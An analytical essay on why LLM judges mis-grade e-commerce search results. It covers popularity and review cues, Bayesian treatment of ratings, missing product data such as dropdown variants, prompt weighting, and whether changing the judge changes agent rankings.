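A label such as "written in 1950" is rare in real grading work. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses cues that a shopping agent or a recruiter's assistant would encounter. In the shopping task, one product meets every requirement in the query, and each alternative lacks exactly one, such as the requested brand. The researchers attach a cue to one of the alternatives and record how often the model still picks the right product. The paper and job tasks work the same way. The paper task compares a clearly accepted paper with borderline rejections, and the job task compares a candidate who meets all three criteria with candidates who meet two.

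The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the cue appears on a worse option.

| Cue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product: thousands sold last month | −24.0 | −28.5 | −19.5 | −18.5 |
| Product: famous brand | −10.0 | −9.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Paper: prestigious affiliation | −32.5 | −38.0 | −10.0 | −17.0 |
| Paper: 12,000 GitHub stars | −25.5 | −12.0 | −8.0 | −16.0 |
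| Candidate: recommended by a CEO | −20.5 | −42.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Candidate: has a competing offer | +6.5 | +7.0 | +4.0 | +8.0 |

(For Gemini 3 Pro and sales counts, Tang and colleagues print a drop of 24.5, but the two accuracies they list, 84.0 and 55.5, differ by 28.5.)

Small changes in this table mean little, because adding an irrelevant sentence in the shopping task moved accuracy by anywhere from −3.5 to +7 points. The sales counts had a far larger effect on all four models. Training a model to reason did not remove this effect. Accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 66.5% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 87.5% to 66.5% for a version of similar size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

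Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing the effect of a review count, because a sales figure also measures popularity. The product with the high sales figure lacks something the shopper asked for, so choosing it is a mistake if the task is to find the item that fits the request. Supporters of the view can fairly say that popularity outweighed the requested attribute.

It still differs from the Etsy case in two ways. First, the model had to choose one product from several near-equals, while the Etsy judge graded each listing separately. In the recruitment task, when the alternatives missed two criteria instead of one, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 98% or above with every cue. Second, the cue made a poor match look popular, while the Etsy judge penalised a good match for having no sign of popularity. Whether a model does that need not depend on how it treats bestsellers.

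GPT-4o lost 19.5 points because of the sales claim, but only 8.5 when the prompt warned it to guard against bias and put quality first. The model could evidently do better on the same products, so part of the loss came from how it approached the task.

### A star rating as an earlier score

Unlike a date or an affiliation, a star rating is already a grade from other people. A judge that reads "2.1 stars" before choosing its own label could choose a lower one than it otherwise would. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a person's estimate shifts towards a number they have just seen.

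Of the cues above, the majority claim is the closest to this, since it also reports a verdict that others have reached. If it works like an anchor, a larger majority should have a stronger effect. Lukassen and colleagues found that all eight typed decision models changed more verdicts when the claimed majority was 90% than when it was 60%, and that the typical current LLM judge kept 89% of its verdicts at 90% and 93% at 60%. Ye and colleagues, who tested older judges, found that the percentage made little difference.

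Anchoring would explain why a judge marks down the blue linen apron for its 2.1 stars, but it explains the McFadden grade poorly, because a listing without reviews has no number to anchor on. To separate anchoring from a penalty for missing ratings, one could grade the same listing with a low rating, a middling rating, a high rating and no rating. If only anchoring affects the grades, they should rise with the stars, and the unrated version should get the same grade as it would from a judge that never sees ratings. If the unrated version gets a lower grade than that, the judge is penalising the missing rating.

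### Judges that grade too high

Yu and colleagues found that four small open models inflated grades on ordinary text, the opposite of the Etsy judge's error. On passages that people had graded from 0 to 3, the models gave a higher grade than the human assessor in 45% to 67% of cases and a lower one in 5% to 12%.

To find out why, they added one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version answered the question without using its words, by saying that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger. Another listed "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of words that appear together, and a third was the query itself. Most models gave passages with the answer only a middling grade, while the word list raised some models' grades without answering the question. The query raised grades the most. With it, Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages the top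 grade, while Mistral and Qwen were less affected.

Word overlap cannot explain the low McFadden grade, because the listing's title contained the whole query.

Yu and colleagues also found that when they shortened a passage without changing its meaning, the models tended to lower its grade. A listing with no reviews is shorter too, so some of the penalty for missing reviews could be a penalty for brevity. It is unknown whether larger models also do this, but a matched-pair test could control for length by replacing the reviews with equally long neutral text.

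### From labels to review counts

The argument from labels to reviews assumes that the labels carried no information. That was true for the researchers, who assigned them arbitrarily, but the judge could not detect this. Outside an experiment, an explanation of a scientific topic from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one from 2025, and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown source. The judges followed dates, expertise and education, which often predict quality, and mostly ignored gender, which does not. For all six models with figures for both kinds of text, the date also mattered more for factual explanations than for stories, as expected if they were using it as evidence. Claude 3 Haiku is hard to fit into this account, because its 71-point preference for newer stories is larger than any shift in the same study on factual answers.

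These experiments therefore show that judges use background information about a text even when they have the text, often without mentioning it, but not that they follow meaningless cues indiscriminately. Reviews are the same kind of background information, and a rating may be considerably more informative than an invented label. That makes judges more likely to use reviews and ratings, and makes it less obvious that doing so is irrational.

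But the view only requires reviews to be uninformative about the queried attribute. Review counts nearly always are, since the number of people who reviewed a book is almost no evidence of who wrote it. Star ratings are similar, though a very low one could be a sign that the item doesn't match its title. The text of a review can be informative. A buyer who writes "the green is lovely" has supplied the fact that the Etsy judge lacked about the tumbler. Hiding all review text from the judge would make some relevance grades worse, so the defensible version of the view lets a judge use reviews only as evidence about the match.

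The label most like a missing review is "unknown source", because both indicate that information is missing. In *The Silent Judge*, texts with that label lost to every alternative, which is consistent with a judge marking down an unreviewed book from an unfamiliar shop. However, most of those shifts were small, and because every pair had two labels, the experiment cannot show whether "unknown" lowered a text's chances or the other label raised them.

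Unlike most of these judges, the Etsy judge also stated the reason for its grade. Ye and colleagues distinguish explicit biases, which appear in a judge's reasoning, from implicit ones, which do not. Their example of an explicit bias is a judge whose reasoning showed a preference for answers with citations, including fake ones. The McFadden grade looks like an explicit bias too, but the judge may have been applying a standard from its prompt, which mentions reviews. The instructions in the label experiments never asked the judges to consider dates or authorship. On the strict view, the grade is equally wrong whether or not the instructions mention the cue, but the label experiments are weaker evidence about a judge whose instructions do mention it.

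## The view that ratings and reviews are legitimate evidence

Shoppers rarely type everything they want. Someone who searches for "wine tumbler" presumably also wants one that doesn't leak, and the reviews may be the only part of the page where they can find that out. On this view, a judge that stands in for shoppers should consider the same evidence they do, because a judge that ignored reviews would approve pages that real customers dislike.

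Handa and colleagues give this view some support at the start of their paper. They describe the goal of query rewriting as matching the shopper's unstated preferences, such as faster shipping and high-quality reviews. If good reviews are part of what the shopper wants, a listing with no reviews satisfies the search less fully, and the middle label for the McFadden books looks defensible.

### The argument from realism

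Handa and colleagues also defend one of their judge's biases as realistic, but theirs concerns the order of products on the page. Their simulated shoppers bought the first few products much more often than the last few. Real customers favour early results too, so Handa and colleagues believe the bias makes the judge "more reliable for simulating real user behavior".

They apply this argument only to position, not to reviews. In the preceding paragraph, they list heavy reliance on reviews as one of the judge's two failures. A supporter of the view could extend the argument to reviews, since shoppers also favour well-reviewed products, but this would justify only a simulated shopper's decision not to buy the McFadden books, not a lower relevance grade for them. The position bias appeared in the simulated purchases, whereas the missing reviews apparently lowered a relevance label.

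The evidence is weak even for position bias, because search engines try to put the best matches first, and a simulated shopper without that bias would also buy mostly from the top of the page. Separating the two explanations would require shuffling the products. The comparison with real customers relies on earlier research on other sites, so it is unclear whether the simulated shoppers favour early results as much as Etsy's customers do.

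### What a review count adds

A better argument for the view is that ratings contain information about quality, and that the number of reviews indicates how much. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Stars*, use a standard formula for combining the two. A buyer starts with a guess $\mu$, the quality of a typical product. Products' true qualities vary around $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, and individual ratings of one product vary around its true quality with variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ ratings with an average of $\bar r$, the best estimate of the product's quality is

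$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\,\bar r+\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\,\mu \;=\; \frac{n\bar r+m\mu}{n+m}, \qquad m=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

The initial guess therefore counts as much as $m$ reviews. Suppose a typical product deserves 4.0 stars and $m$ is 20, which would be about right if the standard deviation were 1.1 stars among ratings of the same product and 0.25 stars among the products' true qualities.

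| Listing | Average rating | Reviews | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new item with a few happy buyers | 4.8 | 5 | 4.16 |
| An established item | 4.5 | 500 | 4.48 |
| The green tumbler | 4.8 | 917 | 4.78 |
| The blue linen apron | 2.1 | 40 | 2.73 |
| The McFadden books | none | 0 | 4.00 |

The established item ranks above the new one despite its lower average, so a judge that estimates quality should consider review counts. But the McFadden listing, which has no reviews, gets the estimate for a typical product, which places it below the well-reviewed items and far above the apron. A lower estimate would need separate evidence that unreviewed products tend to be worse than average. The tumbler's 4.78 rating is not evidence of whether it comes in green.

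An item with 4.0 stars from 500 reviews has the same estimated quality as an unreviewed one, but its estimate is only about a fifth as uncertain, so a cautious buyer could still prefer it. This may be the best statistical defence of the Etsy judge's hesitation over the missing reviews, though it only gives a reason not to buy.

### How well ratings track quality

The formula assumes that ratings scatter randomly around a product's true quality. *Navigating by the Stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared average Amazon ratings for 1,272 products in 120 categories, such as bike helmets and smoke alarms, with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. The higher-rated of two products did better in the tests only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (University of Colorado Boulder, *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced,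 says CU-Boulder study*, 2016). If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.22. The ratings also did not predict the resale prices of used products.

Price seems to distort ratings. De Langhe and colleagues found that, of two equally good products, the more expensive one tended to get the higher rating. University of Colorado Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* (2025) describes newer research suggesting the opposite, that expensive products lose stars because their buyers expected more. Collecting more reviews would not fix either error, because a precise estimate of how buyers rate a product can still be a poor estimate of how well it works.

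Simonson, in *Imperfect Progress*, called the 2016 conclusions overstated and argued that reviews often greatly improve shoppers' estimates of quality. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) replied in *Star Wars*, restating their claim as one about objective performance. They think shoppers trust ratings far too much as a guide to it. Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, found the same weak link between ratings and test scores. That seems to settle the question about objective performance for products that a laboratory can rank, but we learn less from it about thrillers and handmade necklaces, for which no such test exists.

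Bohren and colleagues tested both kinds of product in an experiment with 2,279 participants, who could pay £1.70 to take one of two celebrity quizzes and earn £0.45 per correct answer, or do a free task with no prize. In one version, one quiz was easier for nearly everyone. Without ratings, 32% of those who bought a quiz chose the easier one. With ratings from earlier participants, that share rose to 73% among later participants, who earned 14% more on average. In the other version, one quiz suited people under 30 and the other people over 50, and the same kind of ratings brought no gain. When the researchers showed separate ratings for each age group, later participants earned 13% more than with pooled ratings.

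These conditions favoured ratings because 97% of buyers left one, whereas on most sites only a self-selected minority do. Even so, pooled ratings helped only when people agreed on what was better. Shoppers want different colours and authors. The tumbler's 4.8 stars may combine the opinions of people who bought it in many colours, but a shopper who types "green" has already said which colour they want. Ratings can help this shopper choose among green tumblers once the judge has identified which ones are green.

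### How shoppers use review counts

If a judge should weigh what shoppers weigh, it matters whether shoppers weigh reviews sensibly. Powell, Yu, DeWolf and Holyoak tested this in *The Love of Large Numbers* (2017), with 105 people in one study and 132 in another. Heck, Seiling and Bröder repeated the test in *The Love of Large Numbers Revisited* (2020), with 244 people and a wider range of ratings. Participants compared pairs of fictitious phone cases, knowing only each case's average rating and number of reviews. One case in each pair had about 150 reviews and the other about 25.

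When two cases had the same average rating, more than 80% of participants preferred the one with more reviews, whether the rating was high or low. This is sensible for highly rated cases but a mistake for poorly rated ones, because more reviews make it more certain that the product is poor. The typical phone case had about 3.7 stars. If that initial guess again counts as 20 reviews, a case with 3.1 stars has an estimated quality of 3.17 with 150 reviews and 3.37 with 25.

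Heck and colleagues also looked at pairs in which a statistical model favoured the less-reviewed case. When the averages differed by at most 0.3 stars, participants chose the more-reviewed case 70.5% of the time, close to the 65.5% that Powell and colleagues found. When the researchers included gaps of up to 1.8 stars, the figure fell to 38.5%. People evidently pay attention to ratings, but a large review count can outweigh a small difference in stars.

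Heck and colleagues add that "bias" may be the wrong word, since it can be rational to follow people who know more than you do. In a real shop, a high review count may mean that many people compared the options and chose this one, a possibility the statistical model ignores. This is a fair argument for using counts, but it is weaker when the people who chose the product rated it 3.1 stars on average.

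De Langhe and colleagues seem to have found the opposite error. The shoppers they studied relied heavily on the average rating, whether it came from many people or few. The two findings are compatible, because shoppers may treat a large number of ratings as a reason to favour a product without using it to decide how much to trust the average.

Every phone case had reviews, but some of the quizzes had none. When neither quiz had a rating, 32% of buyers chose the yellow one, which was less popular at first. When only the blue quiz had a rating, 22% chose yellow if that rating was 4 stars or more, and 39% did if it was lower. We would expect these shifts if buyers assumed the unrated quiz was about average. Etsy shoppers may be more suspicious of a listing with no reviews, because they can wonder why nobody has reviewed it, whereas in the experiment somebody had to go first.

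### Imitating shoppers and grading matches

Suppose a shopper searches for "green phone case" and gets two green cases with 3.1 stars each, one from 150 reviews and the other from 25. They match the query equally well, so a relevance judge should give them the same grade. A judge that advises the shopper should slightly prefer the case with 25 reviews. A judge that imitates shoppers should choose the one with 150 reviews about four times out of five, which would make it a biased relevance grader and a poor adviser.

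This view and the strict one disagree mainly about which of these jobs a judge has. Some judges are meant to imitate shoppers. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then gave a language model a profile of each person and had it repeat the same tasks. The profiles drew on a survey that asked, among other things, how people use product reviews, and a sample profile describes a shopper who cares about "display quality and customer reviews". A model simulating that shopper would be wrong to ignore reviews, though it should ignore them if the profile describes someone who never reads them.

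A judge that relies on reviews may still be unrealistic, because it may rely on them much more or much less than people do. Sun and colleagues' simulated shoppers matched their human counterparts well on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9. (A program that always bought something would also score 0.9 if about 82% of the people did.) But the simulated shopper and its human counterpart chose the same product in only about 2% of pairs. Reviews matter most when choosing between products, so the realism argument needs evidence from that choice, not from the decision to buy.

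The proper role of reviews depends on what each judge is for:

| Use of the judge | What it should get right | Role of ratings and review counts |
|---|---|---|
| Grading search results, as at Allegro | How well the item matches the query | None, though the text of a review may confirm an attribute |
| Grading under a rule that sets a minimum rating, as DoorDash does for some queries | The match and the rule | Whatever the rule specifies |
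| Simulating a particular customer | What that person would do | As much weight as that person gives them |
| Predicting sales | What shoppers in general will buy | As much weight as shoppers give them, mistakes included |
| Buying on a user's behalf | The best item that meets the request | An estimate of quality, used to choose among items that match |

The Etsy judge has two of these jobs, simulating customers and labeling relevance. Handa and colleagues describe each copy of the model as a simulated customer, and they prompt it to "act like a real customer" in the purchase step. But they count the McFadden relevance label as an error, which would make little sense if they wanted the labels to reflect shoppers' caution.

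OptAgent's score can already reflect that caution through the 10% that depends on simulated spending. Keeping this part separate from the relevance grades was useful in the study. For queries about films, television series and other franchises, simulated spending fell slightly for two rounds while the relevance grades improved. That conflict would have been harder to see if the relevance grades had included a product's appeal to buyers.

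## The view that the fault lies in the page data and the prompt

If the judge never received the fact that decides the match, how much weight reviews deserve is a secondary question. The Etsy judge, for example, had no way to learn that the tumbler came in green. On this view, many apparent biases are faults in what people built around the model. Either a program dropped the deciding fact, or the prompt told the model to consider irrelevant details, so a shop that replaced only the model would get much the same errors.

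### How facts disappear between a page and a prompt

When a shopper opens a product page, the server sends a first file, the browser runs the scripts in it, and the scripts fetch more text and pictures, sometimes only when the shopper scrolls or clicks. A program that saves the page too early misses whatever loads later. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) measured an extreme case, in which the program receives an almost empty page. They requested the home pages of 555 merchants with two programs, one that reads only the first file and one that runs the scripts in an automated browser. The simpler program received an almost empty page from 24 sites, while the automated browser received no such pages.

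Dropdown menus can keep information out of a saved page even after the scripts have run. A closed menu shows one option, or just the words "choose a colour". The other options may be in the page's code, or a script may fetch them after a click. A program that copies the visible text or takes a screenshot misses them. Choosing an option can also change the price, the photograph and the stock level, so a program that saves the page once records the facts about only one version of the product. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found a similar problem on a hotel's site, which mentioned a mandatory nightly fee for its default dates but not for the dates they wanted.

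A text-only judge also never receives the product images. The Etsy judge did receive the product image, but a photograph shows whichever version the seller chose, so a picture of a white tumbler is not evidence that the green one is unavailable.

According to Etsy's *Code as Craft* (2026), the details that set a listing apart are often buried in variations, images and long descriptions that also contain return policies and sizing charts. Etsy's engineers trained a model to write a short summary of each listing from this material. They then tested Etsy's relevance classifier on listings that people had labelled. Its macro F1, which gives each label equal weight, was 8.7% higher with the summaries than with keywords from the description.

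The engineers changed only the input, so the old input was limiting the classifier. But they do not say how much of the gain came from variations. The summary model also learned from what buyers clicked, bought and favourited, so its summaries may favour attractive details over plain ones. And each summary is written before anyone searches, so it cannot be tailored to a buyer who asks for green.

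Etsy's production judge probably doesn't make the tumbler error. ZenML's *Semantic relevance evaluation and enhancement framework for e-commerce search* reports that the judge's prompt includes a listing's attributes and variations. Handa and colleagues' program did not collect the options, so the error reflects that program's limits more than any general limit on LLM judges.

People who build shopping agents have known about hidden options for years. The prompt for *LASER* (2023), an early web-shopping agent, includes a warning that an item may offer options that match the request even if its details don't. An agent given this warning can open the item's page and check. The Etsy judge could not click on anything, but a similar warning might at least have led it to treat the colour as unknown.

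### Pages that don't settle the question

Sometimes the program loses nothing and the page itself is at fault. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues built a benchmark for this case. Most benchmarks for shopping agents vary the agent, but this one fixes the shopper's request and asks whether a merchant's site contains enough information to decide it. Each requirement gets one of three ratings:

- Determinate means that the site settles the point, whether or not the offer meets the requirement.
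- Indeterminate means that the page was readable but leaves the point open.
- Unknown means that the program could not observe the evidence.

A product's version counts as determinate only if the page ties the price to that exact version and the site's machine-readable data does not contradict it.

Four large merchants were assessed in full, with one request each, and none of their sites had enough information to confirm that the offer met the request. A resort, for example, listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but gave no basis for working out the tax, so an agent that read every word still could not tell whether the stay fitted the budget. In a broader check of 330 online stores, a simple program could work out the total cost at only 18. It failed at 178, 137 because of tax and 41 because of shipping.

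These figures are more relevant to prices than to colours. Stores with enough readable evidence to rank averaged 99.9 out of 100 on checks of what the product is, which version it is and whether it is available, compared with 62 on checks of costs, delivery and returns. The 99.9 overstates how well stores did, because several of those checks could only pass or stay unknown. Still, there is no evidence here that shops routinely fail to publish their colours. When a judge lacks the colour, the fault more likely lies in the program that prepared the prompt.

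The tumbler error also occurred in the part of the study covering the 330 stores, where fixed rules rather than a language model assigned every rating. When an AI model later checked 192 of the ratings on costs, delivery and returns against the saved pages, it agreed with 85% of the passes but only 57% of the failures. The rules had often failed a term that the page did state, and for seven merchants they had recorded a term as absent based on a page with no policy text. Fixed rules have no bias toward popular products, so a fact can be recorded as absent because it was not in the text even when that bias plays no part.

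The benchmark reports how much its scores depend on missing evidence. If $L$ is the weight of the tests that a site passes and $C$ the weight of the tests that anyone could decide, the true score lies between

$$100\,L \quad\text{and}\quad 100\,(L + 1 - C).$$

The tumbler passes on "bridesmaid" and "wine tumbler", but whether it is green is unknown. With equal weights for the three terms, $L$ and $C$ are both two thirds, so the score lies between 67 and 100. The judge's middle label corresponds to the bottom of that range.

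### Agreement with and without extracted facts

The most direct evidence that better data improves a judge comes from *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that pick products for a particular shopper. The judge, GPT-5-mini, gets a checklist of about 20 requirements for each shopper, covering brand, price, reviews, function, appearance and purchase terms. It answers yes or no to each requirement for every product the agent picked.

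Before the judge starts, a program opens the product page in an automated browser, waits for the content to load and takes screenshots of the whole page. A second model, which can also search the web, receives the screenshots and the page's address. It writes out the brand, price, description, delivery options, customer reviews and anything else it finds. The judge then works from this text.

To test the judge, Kim and colleagues sampled 50 instances, each a product with its checklist. Two people independently graded each instance. The judge graded the same instances both with all of its material and with parts of it removed.

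| What the judge received | Kappa with human graders |
|---|---|
| Address, screenshots and extracted product information | 0.73 |
| Address and screenshots | 0.44 |
| Address alone | 0.38 |

The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77, which would mean agreeing on about 90% of the requirements if every grader marked about 30% of them as met. Under the same assumption, the judge would agree with people on roughly 89% of the requirements with the full material, 76% with the address and screenshots, and 74% with the address alone. With the extracted text, the judge agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The same model did much worse without it, so an engineer who tested only the weaker setups might have blamed the model.

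It is less clear which facts had been missing. The judge also had the screenshots in the 0.44 condition, so much of the information it lacked was probably already in them. The extraction may have helped by turning the pictures into text, or the second model may have found new facts on the web. The human graders also consulted the extracted information, although they opened the product page too. If an extracted price was wrong, it could have misled both the graders and the judge, and the table would count their shared error as agreement.

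The test also does not isolate the effect of dropdown menus, because no condition added or removed a list of options. A screenshot doesn't show the options inside a closed menu, but it does capture colours on sites that display them as a row of small pictures. The experiment supports the general claim that a judge needs usable product data, but we cannot tell from it how many errors come from hidden variants.

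### When the human misses the fact

People grading products can also miss facts, which can make a correct judge appear wrong. Miao and Song had human annotators and an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, grade the same query-restaurant pairs for DoorDash. Colleagues from several teams then reviewed some of the pairs and agreed on grades. Some of the published disagreements are below, with human grades on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (fully relevant).

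| Query | Restaurant | Human | Judge | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keto noodles | hot pot | 0 | relevant | The human missed shirataki noodles on the menu |
| baked wings | pizza | 0.5 | relevant | 1.0, because the wings are oven-roasted |
| fast healthy wings | healthy bowls | 1.0 | not relevant | 0, because the only wings are cauliflower |
| baked salmon | bento | 1.0 | not relevant | 0.8, because it has salmon, but not baked |

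In the first case, the menu contained the deciding fact, which the judge used and the human overlooked. Anyone who compared the judge's grade with the original human label would have counted the grade as an error. In the second case, the human identified the right dish but did not treat "oven-roasted" as "baked", and the judge was too strict about the salmon.

How often this happens is uncertain. Miao and Song do not say how they chose the 35 ratings, 19 of which turned out to be wrong, and a sample of suspicious disagreements would contain far more errors than a random one. They also report that, across 6,824 judgments, the human labels "mostly relevant", "partially relevant" and "irrelevant" each differed from the reviewed grade more than 30% of the time, while there was little disagreement over clearly relevant results.

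Even the reviewed grades are unreliable in places. For "vanilla coffee", the article says in one place that the judge was right to reject a café that sold only "vanilla milk", but elsewhere gives that café a reviewed grade of 1.0. The article also faults a human annotator for accepting a restaurant rated 4.69 for a query containing "best", since the rule required 4.7. Later it lists the same kind of strictness as a fault in the judge, because the app rounds 4.69 up and shows customers 4.7.

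In the rounding problem, a data fault looks like a reasoning fault. The judge compared two numbers correctly, but one of them was not the number on the customer's screen. Miao and Song found another example with "tacos under $20", where the judge approved a restaurant with one $12 taco and twenty dishes at $25 because it assessed the restaurant as a whole instead of filtering by each item's price. They conclude that many of the judge's apparent failures came from missing information, though they give no count.

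The same doubt applies to the Etsy study. Its human graders could open the tumbler's dropdown menu, but they may not have opened every menu. A grader who left one closed would have lacked the same information as the judge.

### When details are costly to inspect

Shopping agents can often request missing facts, so the information they have depends partly on what they request. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment on this by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. In their simulated shop, Tool-Lab, a model has to request each product detail separately, so the researchers can record what it looked up before it chose. Eight language models shopped for coffee. The right choice was the package with the lowest price per unit of weight, and finding it required both the price and the weight.

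The researchers varied how clearly the instructions stated this goal and whether each request had a simulated $10 charge. The table shows how often, on average, the models chose the right coffee.

| Goal | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and requests were costly, the models often did not look up the package weight or the cents in the price. Separating dollars from cents is artificial, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in one field. In that version, the models could still skip the weight.

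These results support both halves of this view. The models could evidently compare unit prices, since they mostly chose correctly when details were easy to get. Making details hard to get lowered the success rate by 60 points with the vague goal but only 11 with the specific one, so a clear instruction made up for most of the difficulty.

But the models' choice not to look up the weight may have been reasonable. Ten dollars is probably more than anyone would save by comparing two bags of coffee, so a shopper who had to pay it might also skip the weight. For a real agent, a lookup instead means things like extra time, extra page loads and a longer prompt. The experiment shows that models look up less information when lookups are expensive, but it doesn't measure how often they skip information because it is in an ordinary dropdown menu.

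Some agents rarely explore even when it takes little effort. In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that for small agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop, going to the next page, going back or returning to the start made up about 1% of actions at most. The agents had learned from recordings of people shopping, in which such steps made up only 0.1% of actions. This is a fault in the training data, and a more complete product page would not fix it.

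### Relevance on the page and relevance in fact

Giving the judge more data can also change what its grade measures. Search engineers sometimes distinguish perceived relevance, which is how well a product seems to match a search based on what the page shows, from actual relevance, which is how well it matches once someone understands the product thoroughly. Each field an engineer adds to the prompt can move the grade from perceived towards actual relevance, although the product stays the same. The grade then partly measures how fully the shop has described the product to the model.

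If the tumbler's photograph shows a white cup and its title does not mention colours, many shoppers who want green will scroll past it. A judge with the full list of options should give it the top label, and a judge with only the photograph and title should give it a lower one. Both can be right, because the first grades the product and the second grades how it looks in the results. A shop needs the first grade to know whether its search engine found suitable products, but the second is more useful for knowing whether shoppers will notice them.

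The Etsy judge received the description and four reviews, which is more than shoppers usually see in a list of results, but not the menu on the product page. Its labels therefore did not exactly measure either how relevant an item looks in the list or how relevant it actually is. The human graders could open the product page, so their labels were closer to actual relevance.

### Prompts that ask for something else

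A judge with complete data will still give poor relevance grades if its instructions describe a different task. OpenSearch's sample prompt for online shops instructs the model to "rate the relevance" of each result from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.4 for an exact product match, 0.3 for brand reputation, 0.2 for a competitive price and 0.1 for availability. It also includes an instruction to prioritise popular brands.

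Suppose a shopper searches for "blue linen apron", and one result is exactly that, in stock but expensive and from an unknown maker. It scores 0.4 for the match and 0.1 for availability, or 0.5 in total. A tea towel from a famous brand, cheap and in stock, scores nothing for the match but 0.6 overall. A judge that followed the prompt exactly would rank the tea towel above the apron. The bias towards famous brands comes from the prompt's scoring weights, but someone who saw only the grades would attribute it to the model.

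The Etsy prompt, with its instruction to consider reviews, is a milder case, since its definition of the label still depends on the match.

### What better data would leave unfixed

Better data would probably have corrected the tumbler's grade but not the Freida McFadden listing's, because there the judge had already recognised the match.

Kim and colleagues' results hint at a similar split. They report agreement as correlations for each type of requirement, with the judge using the full extracted information.

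| Requirement | Judge and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Appearance | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Purchase terms | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Price | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Brand | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Reviews | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The judge agreed with people on function and appearance, which would include colour, as closely as people agreed with each other. The largest remaining gap was on reviews, though this may be noise in a sample of 50 instances. The judge was right to consider reviews, since they were part of what these shoppers had asked for. Still, we would expect this pattern if better data fixed errors about attributes but left a separate problem with reviews.

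The Etsy prompt remains a plausible explanation for the McFadden grade, because it mentions reviews and one of its worked examples lists a low review count as a drawback. Prompt wording can affect a model's judgment. In the shopping experiment by Tang and colleagues, a warning against bias cut the effect of a sales claim on GPT-4o by more than half, though it did not remove it.

One could test this by deleting the instructions about reviews, along with that remark in the example, and grading the same listing again. The test would need four versions, with and without the instructions, and with and without a few hundred bland reviews with no information about the author. Let $D_1$ be the average amount by which the reviews raise the grade when the instructions are present, and $D_0$ the amount when they are absent. The instructions are responsible for $D_1 - D_0$. If $D_1$ were 0.4 and $D_0$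 were 0.1, they would account for three quarters of the effect, and the remaining quarter would come from the model or the rest of the prompt. If $D_0$ were also 0.4, the instructions would have no effect, so rewriting them would not help. Handa and colleagues do not report such a test, so the prompt explanation for the McFadden grade remains a reasonable guess.

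## The view that such errors matter little in averages and rankings

A search team usually runs a judge to choose between two versions of its search engine, so it only needs to know which version is better. If the judge grades every product a little too low, both versions lose the same amount and the better one still wins. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of products. On this view, the Etsy judge's grades for the tumbler and the McFadden books were wrong but fairly harmless, because nobody was going to act on a single label.

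Some mistakes also matter little because confusing two items of nearly equal quality barely changes a system's total. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites Brocai and Becker's study of text ranking, in which disagreements were concentrated among pairs of similar quality.

### Orders that survive a change of judge

One way to test the view is to replace the judge and see whether the systems' ranking changes. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng et al., 2025) did this with shopping agents that had to meet up to 15 requirements per request. An agent's score is the average share of requirements that its recommended products meet.

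| Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | DeepSeek V3.2 as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.3% | 41.1% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 36.6% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.1% | 34.1% | 48.3% |

All three judges put the agents in the same order, even though DeepSeek graded them 11 to 14 points lower than the other judges did and agreed with people less often than Gemini did (68% against 75.6%). The lower grades would matter to a company that required a score of 45%, which would accept every agent under the other two judges and none under DeepSeek. The GPT-5 agent's lead over the DeepSeek agent is less certain than it looks in the table. With GPT-5 as the judge, the lead is 1.3 points, while the DeepSeek agent's score had a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs.

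*Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used five judges to grade four agents on finding Lazada products that fit preferences mentioned in past conversations. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each agent succeeded.

| Agent | GPT-5 as judge | Qwen3-Max as judge | Kimi-K2 as judge | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Qwen3-Next-80B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.5 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 66.5 | 63.0 |
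| GPT-4.1 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.0 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 48.0 | 45.5 | 49.0 | 48.5 | 46.0 |

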